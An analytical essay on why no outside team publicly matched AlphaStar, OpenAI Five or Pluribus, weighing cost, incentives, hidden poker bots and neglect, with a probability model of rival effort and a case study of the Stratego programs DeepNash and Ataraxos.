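Anyone who matched Pluribus in private would have good reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could lead poker sites to look for the bot and opponents to leave the table. Even the suspicion of such bots could make players distrust online poker, as Business Insider pointed out in 2019. Research groups, by contrast, gain nothing from results they don't publish. Publications therefore undercount the bots that have matched Pluribus, although nobody can say by how much.

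Cost would not stop anyone from running a bot like Pluribus. *Let's Read* put the price of a computer that could run Pluribus at under $2,000, and predicted that it would soon pay for itself in online poker. At a table with a $1 big blind and 180 hands an hour, a bot that won 48 mbb per hand, as Pluribus did against professionals, would earn about $8.60 an hour. That is $75,000 a year if it played nonstop, and several bots could play at once.

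These figures leave out the rake. The rake at Patrick's tables was more than twice what Pluribus won from professionals, so a bot with Pluribus's winnings would have lost money there. A bot's owner would look for tables with a lower rake or, more simply, weaker opponents. Patrick's opponents lost 130 mbb per hand on average, including the rake.

This weakens the case that someone has secretly matched Pluribus, because a bot can make money from amateurs without being as good. Poker sites could have many profitable bots, none of which would beat the professionals that Pluribus beat. The owner of such a bot also has little reason to play it against elite professionals, and so may not know how strong it is.

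In poker, the lack of a published equal is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it is in StarCraft II or Dota 2. A secret agent for either of those games would earn its developers little, and a company that had built one would probably show it off, as Tencent and SenseTime did with theirs. In poker, we would expect no publication whether nobody had matched Pluribus or somebody had and was making money from it. Better evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a poker site's records of accounts it closed or a former partner who decided to talk.

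## Why did so few teams try?

In the two video games, a second team would have spent millions of dollars to earn less credit than the first. It would also have needed the game publisher's help, and it could not have played against the system it was trying to match. Teams that never tried rarely explained why, so their reasons have to be inferred from these disadvantages. The teams that succeeded did explain why they stopped, but some observers suspect DeepMind had another reason.

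### How the three projects ended

When DeepMind published AlphaStar's Grandmaster result in October 2019, David Silver told the BBC that the lab "may rest at this point" rather than try to reach the level of the very best players. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, he said the lab wanted to know whether a machine could learn as generally as people do, and games were a place to start. On this account, StarCraft II had served its purpose once AlphaStar played it well, and beating the last hundred or so players would have added little.

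OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition within days of the match against OG, but wrote that "This isn't the end of our Dota work." It planned to use the game to study how systems could learn from less data and cooperate with people. Rerun started training about a month later.

Only the public contest ended, and one win was enough for its purpose. OpenAI had announced the match as a way to help people understand AI progress. In his speech to the audience, *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, said the event was about "something bigger than who wins or loses".

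The day after the match, Irpan (2019) predicted on his blog that OpenAI would not add more heroes, because it planned no more public events and a larger pool would need a lot more compute. OpenAI called the problems with new heroes "fundamentally solvable" and said it had not had time to investigate them. Nobody has since shown a version that beats professionals at the full game, so the prediction has held, but this doesn't confirm Irpan's reasons.

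Facebook had no specific plans to use Pluribus, according to Quartz's *Facebook's poker AI Pluribus can beat humans at Texas hold 'em*. Fortune (2019) quoted Brown as saying the project was "about advancing A.I., not about making a poker bot". Sandholm did have plans for the technology, and his companies were applying similar methods in defence, finance, gaming and health care. Brown returned to poker a year later with ReBeL.

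All these statements come from teams announcing a success. They had little reason to mention failed attempts, so their silence is weak evidence that there were none.

### What a second team could expect to gain

The first teams received a lot of credit. *Science* named Pluribus one of the top ten scientific breakthroughs of 2019, according to SuperDataScience's *A.I. For Crushing Humans at Poker and Board Games* (2022). OpenAI also cared about being first. Brockman told the Dota 2 audience that no AI had ever attempted to play the world champions in an esport, and that a win would be the first time people had seen an AI beat good professionals live, neither of which a second team could claim.

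At least one expert considered StarCraft solved long before the Grandmaster result. Ben Weber, a data scientist at the games company Zynga, had challenged AI researchers about ten years earlier to build a professional-level program for the original StarCraft. In January 2019, he called StarCraft "a solved problem" in *What follows AlphaStar for Academic AI Researchers* (Weber, 2019) and suggested that the field move on. By then AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, but only at Protoss against Protoss on one map, with generous speed limits. Dave Churchill, the researcher who doubted that AlphaStar could play at world champion level, said in October that the game was "nowhere near being 'solved'". A rival team would have had to persuade people that StarCraft was still unsolved before its own result looked new.

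However, two firsts were still available. No AI had beaten the strongest StarCraft II players in a formal series, or professionals at Dota 2 with all its heroes. A team that did either would have gone further than DeepMind or OpenAI, so the lack of credit for coming second can't be the whole explanation. But a newcomer would have had to match AlphaStar or OpenAI Five before achieving either.

The richest potential rivals had also chosen their own games to work on. Kahn points out that Facebook's researchers had worked on StarCraft and that OpenAI had chosen Dota 2. By the end of 2019, DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook had each succeeded in a different game, and each would have had to start almost from nothing to come second in another's game.

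A strong player also had little commercial value, except in poker, where its owner would not want to advertise it. The system that trained it was more useful. OpenAI used Rapid, its training system for OpenAI Five, to teach a robotic hand to turn objects in its fingers. A company could build such a system for its own problem without playing Dota 2. Weber's example of a commercial use is the games company King, which used deep learning to test its puzzle games automatically. That probably doesn't require a world-class player.

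Tencent had more to gain than most because it publishes Honor of Kings. It used 320 graphics processors for its full training run on that game, more than twice as many as it used to train TStarBot-X for StarCraft II, which another company owns.

### A bill that most universities could not pay

Weber thought that academics could no longer compete on games of this size. DeepMind had a large stock of TPUs, help from Blizzard's engineers and recorded games by strong players. He wrote that small improvements on a benchmark were "no longer viable" as research if a company could solve the whole problem with huge amounts of compute.

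He advised academics to choose smaller problems and to publish their code and data so that others could build on their work. He also recommended frequent tests against people, methods that learn with less compute, and transfer learning, which means applying what a program learned on one task to another. He wrote that researchers who still wanted to work on the big challenges would do best to leave university for a company such as DeepMind or OpenAI. If many people took that advice, these companies would have hired some of the researchers most likely to compete with them.

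Much of the later academic work went in the direction Weber recommended, though he may not have influenced it. Huang and colleagues describe three ways to avoid AlphaStar's costs:

- Study one part of the game, such as combat.
- Simplify the full game, for example by giving the agent ready-made sequences of actions.
- Switch to a simpler game that runs faster.

They chose the last. AlphaStar used about 300,000 times as many processor-hours as their best agent, without counting its TPUs.

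DeepMind's researchers disputed that money was the obstacle. Silver told Rock Paper Shotgun that an academic institution could probably achieve similar results "if they used their resources effectively". Vinyals said his team had used the same computing resources that many academics use to train image models, and that AlphaStar had about 200 years of playing experience.

These claims are hard to accept. Academics may use the same kind of hardware, but few could afford as much of it, since one AlphaStar training run would cost about $3.2 million at public prices. The figure of 200 years also seems too low for the whole project. DeepMind ran 192,000 games at once, which would add up to about 23,000 years of play over 44 days at normal speed. Vinyals may have meant a single agent, or the games may have run much more slowly than normal. The team also had a reason to play down its resources, because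 the interviewer wanted to know how much of the success came from money and how much from ingenuity.

Silver may still be right that a rich university or a group of universities could have paid, so cost explains why most academics stayed out but not why all of them did. Cost doesn't explain why so few teams tried in poker, because Pluribus was cheap to train. A rival there had to rebuild the withheld code and find elite professionals to play against.

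### Dependence on the game's publisher

Outsiders reverse engineered the original StarCraft, without its publisher's help, to build an interface through which programs could read the game and give commands. Weber says the interface had problems as a result. StarCraft II was easier to work with because DeepMind and Blizzard released development tools and 65,000 recorded games in August 2017. By 2020, Tencent had more than 300,000 games to learn from, so a lack of data or tools probably did not keep serious teams away.

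Access to the official ladder was a bigger problem. Players agreed to face AlphaStar by ticking a checkbox in the game. DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity because, as Silver told Scientific American, the team wanted the test to be "like a blind experiment". An outsider needed Blizzard's permission to add a checkbox to the game or enter a program on its ladder, and Tencent did not have it. Without that permission, even an agent as strong as AlphaStar would have had only weaker tests, such as arranged games against a few invited players.

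Publishers also keep changing their games. OpenAI's final version played 17 heroes instead of 18 because OpenAI removed Lich after Valve changed him too much. In StarCraft II, Weber expected AlphaStar's training to cope with small rule changes but perhaps not with new maps, since early surprise attacks often depend on a map's layout.

The companies that own StarCraft II and Dota 2 update the games. A rival team can train on an old version, but its human opponents will be practising the current one. If the team keeps up with the updates, it has to pay for more training, and its final system plays a different version from the one used for the original result. Poker avoids these problems because its rules stay the same and no company owns it.

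### No old champion to play against

The simplest way to show that a new system is as strong as an old one is to have them play each other, as OpenAI did with Rerun. Outsiders can't do this with any of the three systems. In January 2019, Weber was already worried that other researchers had no clear way to test their programs against AlphaStar. OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five for only four days, and according to Fortune, Pluribus's developers decided not to put it online for anyone to play. DeepMind released recordings of AlphaStar's ladder games, but a new program can't play against a recording.

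Huang and colleagues could test their agents much more easily in their simpler strategy game, because programs from earlier competitions were available. They ran 100 games against each of 13 other bots. Anyone who builds a new agent can run the same test and compare the results directly.

Human professionals are only a partial substitute for the missing opponent. Dota 2 professionals earn their living from tournaments with the full list of heroes, so they have little reason to practise a version with 17. One follower of the game argued after the OG match that they would take the limited version seriously only for a large prize, perhaps $1 million. A research team whose system beat today's champions at that version could not be sure whether the system had matched OpenAI Five or the champions were out of practice.

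This uncertainty also reduces the reward, because a team might spend millions of dollars building a system as strong as the original and still be unable to prove it.

### Where the researchers went

Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar with Silver, later became a technical co-lead of Gemini, Google's family of language models. In The Decoder's *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift*, he describes specialised systems such as AlphaStar as only a first step towards agents that act on their own. He compares today's language models to a "CPU", a foundation for developers to build on. Some of the skills carry over to language models, because AlphaStar's imitation stage resembled the way they are trained.

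Vinyals gave this account after he had moved to language models, so he naturally presented his earlier work as a step towards them. The account doesn't show that he stopped working on StarCraft II for that reason.

Brown stayed close to games for longer. In April 2022, nearly three years after Pluribus, SuperDataScience introduced him as a research scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, who worked on game theory and on AI systems with several interacting agents.

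Language models are unlikely to have ended the three projects, because the public contests were over in 2019 and ChatGPT made language models a mass product only in late 2022. They better explain why so few teams came back. People who know how to train large neural networks on thousands of processors have had more profitable work since then. Even recent StarCraft II projects, such as *Compiled Agency* and *JEV-Star*, mainly test language models.

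The evidence about compute is more indirect. OpenAI's main lesson from Dota 2 was the value of scale. That would have given it good reason to use its processors where it expected more scale to help most, which was unlikely to be a game it had already won. This is an inference about OpenAI's priorities, and OpenAI did not give this reason when it retired the system.

### Was DeepMind stuck?

Some observers think that DeepMind stopped because closing the remaining gap to the best players was too hard. Soon after the Grandmaster paper appeared, one commentator argued that DeepMind had realised it needed another breakthrough and had presented its retreat as a victory, but withdrew the claim when a newer version of AlphaStar won four of five show matches against Serral, the 2018 world champion.

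These show matches are weaker evidence than the score suggests. Serral played without a warm-up or his own equipment, and two of AlphaStar's wins were very close. A streamer who played AlphaStar at the same event reportedly won seven of ten games and had largely worked out how to beat it by the end. If that account is right, strong players could still learn to exploit AlphaStar within a day.

In January 2019, a version of AlphaStar that had to use the game's camera lost a live rematch to Komincz in front of tens of thousands of fans. Smithsonian Magazine called the loss a blow for DeepMind. The defeat is weak evidence of the method's limits, because AlphaStar became much stronger over the following months.

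The developers gave better support for the theory. In December 2019, Vinyals and Wünsch said on a StarCraft talk show that AlphaStar was worse at scouting than at other parts of the game. Scouting means checking what an opponent is building so that the player can prepare the right response. They said that AlphaStar looked for a few kinds of building and that its poor scouting held it back. The best players would be the most likely to exploit this, since they can choose from many strategies.

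AlphaStar was still improving when DeepMind last tested it on the ladder, having risen from the top 0.5% of players to the top 0.2% in its final 17 days of training. But two measurements aren't enough to tell whether its progress was slowing or whether more training would have fixed its scouting.

DeepMind could also have been both stuck and uninterested. If reaching the level of the best players would have taken ten times as much training, DeepMind could probably have paid for it but might have decided that the result was not worth the money. Silver's remark that the lab "may rest" would fit this case as well as it fits a lab that had run out of ideas.

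Even if DeepMind was stuck, that wouldn't explain why nobody matched AlphaStar. A rival only needs to reach Grandmaster with all three races, which DeepMind had already shown was possible. The theory is about the harder goal of beating the world's best players. DeepMind's decision to stop before reaching that goal may have discouraged other teams, who could reasonably have thought that if DeepMind couldn't do it, they couldn't either.

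The strongest evidence for the theory would be training records in which AlphaStar's rating stopped rising despite longer training or larger networks. Records of work after 2019 that failed against top professionals would also help, as would a team member's account that the group had run out of ideas. Outside DeepMind, the best evidence would be a well-funded team that stopped improving at about AlphaStar's level. A rating that was still climbing steadily at the end, as Rerun's was, would count against the theory. DeepMind's return to the game in *AlphaStar Unplugged* can't settle the question, because those agents were not allowed to practise.

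## How can one tell "too hard" from "not worth doing"?

Seven years without a rival matching a result are evidence of difficulty only if capable teams spent part of that time trying. The relevant measure is exposure, the total serious effort by rivals in team-years. One team-year is one capable team working for a year towards the original system's playing strength.

### Counting effort instead of years

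Suppose that matches arrive at an average rate of r per team-year and that rivals put in E team-years altogether. The chance that nobody succeeds is

P(no match) = exp(−rE)

The formula comes from dividing the effort into short periods. If r is 1, a team has roughly a one-in-twelve chance of success each month, so the probability that it fails twelve months in a row is (11/12)¹², or about 35%. As the periods get shorter, this probability approaches exp(−1), or about 37%.

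Suppose r is 1 if the task is easy and 0.1 if it is hard, so a match takes one team-year on average in the first case and ten in the second. The table gives the chance of seeing no match in each case, and the odds by which the lack of a match favours "hard".

| Exposure (team-years) | No match if easy | No match if hard | Odds in favour of "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 74% | 15 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 97% | 1.3 to 1 |
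| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

Someone who at first thought "easy" and "hard" equally likely would be 94% sure of "hard" after three team-years without a match, but only 57% sure after 0.3 team-years. The formula counts team-years rather than calendar years, so they would learn nothing from seven years in which nobody worked on the game.

The odds depend on the two rates, which are only illustrative. If a hard task took two team-years instead of ten, three team-years of failure would favour "hard" by 4.5 to 1 instead of 15 to 1.

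The formula also assumes that every month of work is equally likely to bring success, but a team spends its first months writing software and cannot succeed during them. Ten teams that each give up after a month therefore add much less than ten team-months. Teams are not fully independent either. If three teams fail because they all lack the same know-how, their failures provide little more evidence than one would.

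Exposure (E) is harder to measure than the formula is to use. Three companies rebuilt AlphaStar's method, but each worked on the same single race pairing out of nine. If each project counts as one team-year, E is 3 and the lack of a matching result is strong evidence for "hard". If their work doesn't count as an attempt at the full game, E is zero and the lack of a matching result is no evidence either way. Zero is closer to the truth, because none of the three tried to play the full game. But they may have settled for one pairing because the full game looked too hard.

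### When staying away is evidence

The formula takes the amount of effort as given, but a task's difficulty also affects how many teams try it. If teams avoid a task because they can see it is hard, low exposure is itself a sign of difficulty.

Whether a lack of attempts is evidence that a result is hard to match depends on the prize, which includes everything a team values, such as publicity, new staff and technology it can use elsewhere. Suppose a team tries only if it expects to gain more than it spends. Suppose also that matching the result costs $3 million if the task is easy (roughly the public price of one AlphaStar training run) and $30 million if it is hard.

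| Prize | If easy (cost $3 million) | If hard (cost $30 million) | What staying away tells us |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Stays away | Stays away | Nothing |
| $10 million | Tries | Stays away | The task is hard |
| $50 million | Tries | Tries | The model has missed something |

Staying away is therefore evidence of difficulty only when the prize is more than an easy task would cost but less than a hard one would. Nobody would try even an easy task for a $1 million prize, and a team that passes up a $50 million prize must have some other reason, such as a lack of money or staff.

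The second row also assumes that teams know the cost in advance. Suppose the prize is $10 million and a team thinks "easy" and "hard" are equally likely. The average cost is $16.5 million, so the team stays away even if the task is easy. It would try only if it were at least 74% sure that the task was easy. A team's decision to stay away therefore reflects what it believed about the task, and it may have been wrong.

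A team could also run a small trial first. If a $1 million trial would show whether the task is easy, it is worth running, because it brings a 50% chance of a $7 million profit. If the task turns out to be hard, the team drops the project. A series of abandoned trials would be good evidence of difficulty, but companies have little reason to announce them, so the public record may look as if nobody had been interested.

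A university that can't raise the $3 million needed for an easy task will stay away even if the prize is $10 million. The absence of a rich company that would benefit from success is therefore better evidence that a task is too hard than the absence of a hundred university groups.

Nobody has measured the reward for being the second team to master a game, but biology offers evidence on how much teams lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied teams racing to work out the structure of the same protein. They could identify the races because researchers deposit their structures in a shared database, usually before publication. Teams that lost were only 2.6% less likely to publish, so second place was still worth a lot.

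But the losing teams in these races had finished their work before they learned that another team had beaten them, and they lost more citations when the gap between the two publications was longer. A team that started on StarCraft II after AlphaStar's Grandmaster result would have finished at least a year behind, and everyone would have known it was second. It would probably have received less credit, relative to the winner, than a scooped biologist does.

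### How often people discover the same thing twice

Most discoveries happen only once, and this is usually not because they were unusually hard. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, collects estimates from several fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. The figure for US patents was about 0.02%.

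Clancy then asks what would happen if the first discoverer had given up. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the idea each year, it has a 54–67% chance of still being unpublished after 20 years. For an important idea, with a 10% chance of publication each year, that falls to 12%.

By the same arithmetic, the chance of seven years passing without a second discovery is 81–87% for an ordinary idea and 48% for an important one. Such a gap is therefore normal for ordinary research and unsurprising even for important research.

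Game results differ from these discoveries because rivals could read how the first team did it. That makes the work easier, but it also removes much of the reward. Clancy points out that people capable of rediscovering something usually hear about the original and work on something else. This deterrent effect may be modest, at least for patents. When the US patent office began publishing applications earlier, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5–15%.

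Clancy's yearly rates combine how hard an idea is to find with how many people are looking, which the exposure formula separates. The protein data suggest that the number of people matters a great deal. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and proteins whose structures were likely to earn more citations attracted more teams. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) builds a model on the same idea, in which the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors. This is the cost-and-prize model with scientific credit as the prize.

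This evidence shows that a problem can have a low rate of rediscovery without being hard. It can't show that difficulty is unimportant, because scientists may also avoid proteins they expect to be hard. Clancy concludes that ideas that look important in advance probably have several potential discoverers, and that the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only later.

The Cold War is an extreme example. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation from each other for decades and developed different specialities. After the isolation ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Fewer American mathematicians worked in those areas, though they didn't lack talent. Clancy cautions that the end of the isolation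 didn't clearly improve the quality of mathematics, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important results.

### Neglect and sudden jumps

A lack of competition can also explain why the original results looked so sudden. The AI researchers Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or all at once. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, said that things are easier to improve when people haven't spent much money on them. He thought a jump like that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, happens when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers.

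AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a similar point with a deliberately silly example. The number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns in the world could jump if one rich person became interested, because nobody else is trying to make them.

AI Impacts also explains why competition should make jumps in value for money rarer. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would also cost far more. In a neglected area, nobody has spent that money, so the first well-funded team can make many cheap improvements at once.

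If few people worked on a problem before or after a breakthrough, there would be a sudden record and then years without a rival, even if the winner had no secret technique.

StarCraft went a decade without a strong program, which looked like good evidence that the game was hard until DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster. Earlier developers had worked on it for many years, but with far less computing power, so their failures were weak evidence about whether an attempt on DeepMind's scale would succeed.

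Poker fits this pattern less well, because Pluribus came after many years of steady progress and still has no published equal. A lack of matching results can therefore follow gradual improvement as well as a sudden jump.

The wider evidence that neglect is linked to jumps is mixed. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a related debate, most of the jumps were in features that people valued but that were only part of what made a technology useful.

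Shells from the Paris Gun, which Germany used to bombard Paris in the First World War, beat the height record, but the gun was not much use as a weapon. Armies had little reason to compete over height for its own sake, which left room for one project to break the record by a wide margin.

AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so its count doesn't show how common jumps are. Nuño Sempere tried to survey technologies without this bias and found jumps in 24% of them. That is more than we would expect from the argument for gradual progress, but it doesn't show whether jumps are more common in neglected areas.

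The evidence from games is also thin. AI Impacts did not investigate whether anyone had worked on playing several games with one system before DeepMind's AlphaZero did it. Christiano admitted he didn't know in much detail what had happened in board games. Both applied a general theory to these cases, so the cases don't independently support it.

Competition doesn't always prevent jumps. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to gradual progress. They were a huge jump in explosive power for their weight, though AI Impacts doubts that they were a jump in cost-effectiveness.

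Yudkowsky mainly objected that neglected things can be very valuable. He said that major advances often happen where so few people are investing that their efforts don't overlap, as with the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first nuclear reactor. At the time of AlphaGo, companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's processors was building anything like it.

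If he is right, something nobody tried may still have been worth trying, because people can overlook a large reward. This is less likely for the three games after 2019, because the results were famous and rivals knew that the task was possible. They could still have overestimated what it would cost to match the results, particularly in poker, where Pluribus's training was so cheap.

Whether a field looks neglected also depends on how it is defined. In Yudkowsky's example, software in general was crowded, but Go programs with large budgets were not. Similarly, many people work on computer poker, but few work on the six-player game. After any jump, somebody can define the field narrowly enough to call it neglected. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar problem, "reference class tennis", in which each side of an argument keeps choosing comparisons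 that support its own view.

A fixed definition of a match reduces this problem, because researchers can count team-years towards it without adjusting the boundaries to suit the result.

### Five signs to look for

Since exposure and prizes are hard to measure, a verdict has to rest on several indirect signs.

| Sign | If the result is too hard | If it is not worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| Failed serious attempts | Several well-funded teams try and fall short | Few or no teams try |
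| Partial results as compute rises | Strength levels off below the original | Strength keeps rising until the team stops |
| Size of the prize | Large, and nobody claims it | Small for anyone but the first team |
| Cheap later success | None, even when teams return to the game | A team that returns succeeds quickly |
| Statements by those who declined | They tried or studied it and saw no way to do it | They had better uses for their time and money |

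Failed serious attempts are the most direct evidence that a result is too hard to match, because each one adds to how much rivals have tried. But they count only if the team was aiming for the original system's playing strength and had a realistic chance of reaching it.

If a partial result keeps improving with compute, more money may be enough to close the remaining gap. A plateau may mean that an idea is missing, or only that there was a problem with that training run. OpenAI Five's original network levelled off below the strength that Rerun later reached, so a rival who had seen only the first run could have mistaken its plateau for the limit of the method.

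One has to estimate the reward for matching a result from what others earned or offered. The reward for a copy is roughly limited to the publicity the first team received, unless the second team has another use for the system, such as making money from it or improving its own game.

If a later team succeeds on a small budget, that is strong evidence that the task was not too hard by then. It may still have been too hard earlier, because processors become cheaper and methods improve. To judge the difficulty in 2019, we would need to know whether the later team used anything that was unavailable then. It also matters whether that team built the original system, since its developers would already know which mistakes to avoid.

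Statements from people who declined to try are useful if they were made before anyone knew the outcome and include details, such as a budget that managers refused. A general remark that a team had lost interest is weaker evidence, because it is more comfortable to say than "we couldn't do it".

### Verdicts on the three games

| | StarCraft II | Dota 2 | Six-player poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed serious attempts | None known at the full game | None known | None published |
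| Partial results as compute rises | Still improving when DeepMind stopped | Still improving when OpenAI stopped Rerun | Compute was not the obstacle |
| Prize for a second team | Small | Small | Small in public, possibly larger in private |
| Cheap later success | Only in one race pairing | By OpenAI itself, and by Tencent in a similar game | None published |
| Statements by those who declined | Academics blamed the cost | None known | None known |
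| Most likely explanation | Not worth the cost, though the full game may also be very hard | Not worth doing | Not worth doing in public |
| Confidence | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate, but low on whether a private match exists |

The verdict is least certain for StarCraft II. The three companies succeeded in one pairing, so they could make the basic method work, but Tencent's early failures leave open how hard the other eight pairings would have been. In the cost-and-prize model, a company may stop at one pairing because it thinks the rest is too expensive, or because it thinks one pairing brings most of the publicity. An internal budget or plan for the full game would help to show which reason applied, as would a close look at ROA-Star's races and limits.

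Outside teams made almost no known attempts to match OpenAI Five at Dota 2, so the lack of rival results is almost no evidence of whether the task was too hard. The judgment that it was not too hard rests on OpenAI's retrained agent, Rerun, and on Tencent's success in Honor of Kings, which suggest that the method was repeatable and that outsiders could learn it. Confidence is only moderate because no outside team is known to have tested its skills on Dota 2 itself.

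Poker is harder to fit to the cost-and-prize model than it first appears. Matching Pluribus would cost far less than matching either video-game result, so even a modest prize should have attracted somebody, unless its search was much harder to rebuild than the paper suggests. That difficulty is less likely given the strong two-player programs other groups have built. A better explanation is that the public prize is very small and anyone pursuing the private prize has reason to keep quiet.

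If the owners of successful systems keep some secret and announce only a share s of them, the exposure formula also changes, and the chance of seeing no match becomes exp(−rsE). If they announced one in five, with the same rates as before, three team-years of serious work without an announced match would favour "hard" by only 1.7 to 1, instead of 15 to 1.

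## What happened when a team returned to a neglected game?

When a team returns to a neglected game and succeeds cheaply, the game may have been easy all along, or somebody may have found a better method since. The best-documented example is Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash fell short of the best human players, although its training would cost millions of dollars at 2025 prices. Three years later, a small university team beat the most decorated player in the game's history with a program that cost less than $8,000 to train.

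### Why poker methods fail at Stratego

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a ten-by-ten board. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and usually the lower-ranked one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy's Flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

Stratego's pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. Pluribus kept a probability for each of the 1,326 hands an opponent might hold in poker, but no computer can do the same for every Stratego arrangement, so the search methods that worked in poker don't carry over.

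### DeepNash

DeepNash learned by self-play and did not look ahead during a game. Its learning algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics, changed how the two sides adapted to each other so that training approached a Nash equilibrium instead of cycling around it. Earlier programs had barely reached amateur level.

DeepMind tested DeepNash in April 2022 on Gravon, a website for playing board games. It won 42 of 50 games and reached the top three of the site's rankings for that year and for all time. This does not establish that DeepNash was close to the best human level, because most strong players had left Gravon by then, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. The site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 players. DeepNash's opponents also did not know that they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look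 for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly.

Sokota and colleagues built the rival program, so they had an interest in making DeepNash look weak. But a later exhibition at the 2023 Stratego World Championship supports their assessment. DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

Before 2025, Stratego looked too hard. A rich laboratory had worked on it for several years with dozens of researchers and had fallen short. There is also some evidence that few others were trying. Apart from DeepNash, Sokota and colleagues compare their program only with Stratego programs from a benchmark that dates back to a 2012 programming competition. Their program won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of those older programs.

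### Ataraxos

The new program, Ataraxos, came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, New York University, Stanford and MIT. They first described it in November 2025, in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, and later extended the paper to other games.

Like DeepNash, Ataraxos learned entirely by self-play. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another learned to move them. The main new idea concerns regularisation, a penalty that keeps a strategy close to random play. A small example shows why such a penalty helps. Suppose that a rock-paper-scissors program faces an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, paper is worth 0.1 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.1. If the penalty has strength α, the best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to

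exp(q(a)/α)

where q(a) is the action's value. With α at 0.5, the program plays paper 40% of the time, rock 33% and scissors 27%. With α at 0.01, it plays paper practically every time, which invites the opponent to switch to scissors and starts the usual cycle.

A strong penalty prevents these swings but keeps the program too close to random play. Sokota and colleagues therefore began with a strong penalty and large changes to the strategy, then reduced both during training. When they reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but became predictable, learned little more and was often easy to exploit. Reducing it too slowly left the program's play underdeveloped.

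They also trained the move network only on moves that had turned out much better or much worse than expected, which were about a quarter of the moves played. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. The program also ended up stronger, though the researchers don't fully understand why.

### Searching without listing every possibility

Ataraxos also looked ahead during a game, which DeepNash did not. A third network, trained on the self-play games, guessed the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos used this network to generate plausible arrangements of those pieces, simulated play after each candidate move for up to 40 moves, and estimated how good the resulting positions were. It needed only a sample of likely arrangements, so the total number of possible ones did not matter.

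The program did not simply play the move with the highest estimate, because that would make it predictable. It chose the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(a)q(a) − 0.02 · KL(p‖π) − 0.002 · KL(p‖ρ)

where q(a) is the estimated value of move a, π is the move network's strategy and ρ is a nearly random one. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. Suppose that both π and ρ make two moves equally likely. If the search finds that the first is worth 0.01 more than the second, its probability rises from 50% to 61%. If the difference is 0.05, the probability rises to 91%.

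When the researchers removed the penalty for leaving the network's strategy, the program's Elo rating dropped to 1,733, far below the 2,095 it had without any search. The search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share. With the penalty, search raised the rating to 2,218, a gain of about 120 points, which is enough to win about two games in three against the version without search.

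### The match against Pim Niemeijer

The opponent, Pim Niemeijer, has won four world championships and has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. He played 20 games over three weeks and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could prepare between games and reuse any trick that worked. He received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. If the two players were equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have had a 17 in 65,536 chance, or about 0.03%, of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games weren't really independent because Niemeijer could learn from them, but that should have helped him.

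This is a better test than any that AlphaStar or OpenAI Five had, because the best player had time to look for weaknesses and was paid to find them. One person could still have a style that suits the program, so it is also useful that visitors to the 2025 World Championship played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

DeepNash and Ataraxos have never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match and offered to build the software for it, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The best comparison is therefore with human players:

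| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Less than $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| World Championship exhibition | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

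The estimate of how long DeepNash trained, and therefore of how much it cost, relies on one developer's memory. But even if training took only one month, DeepNash would have cost more than 100 times as much as Ataraxos.

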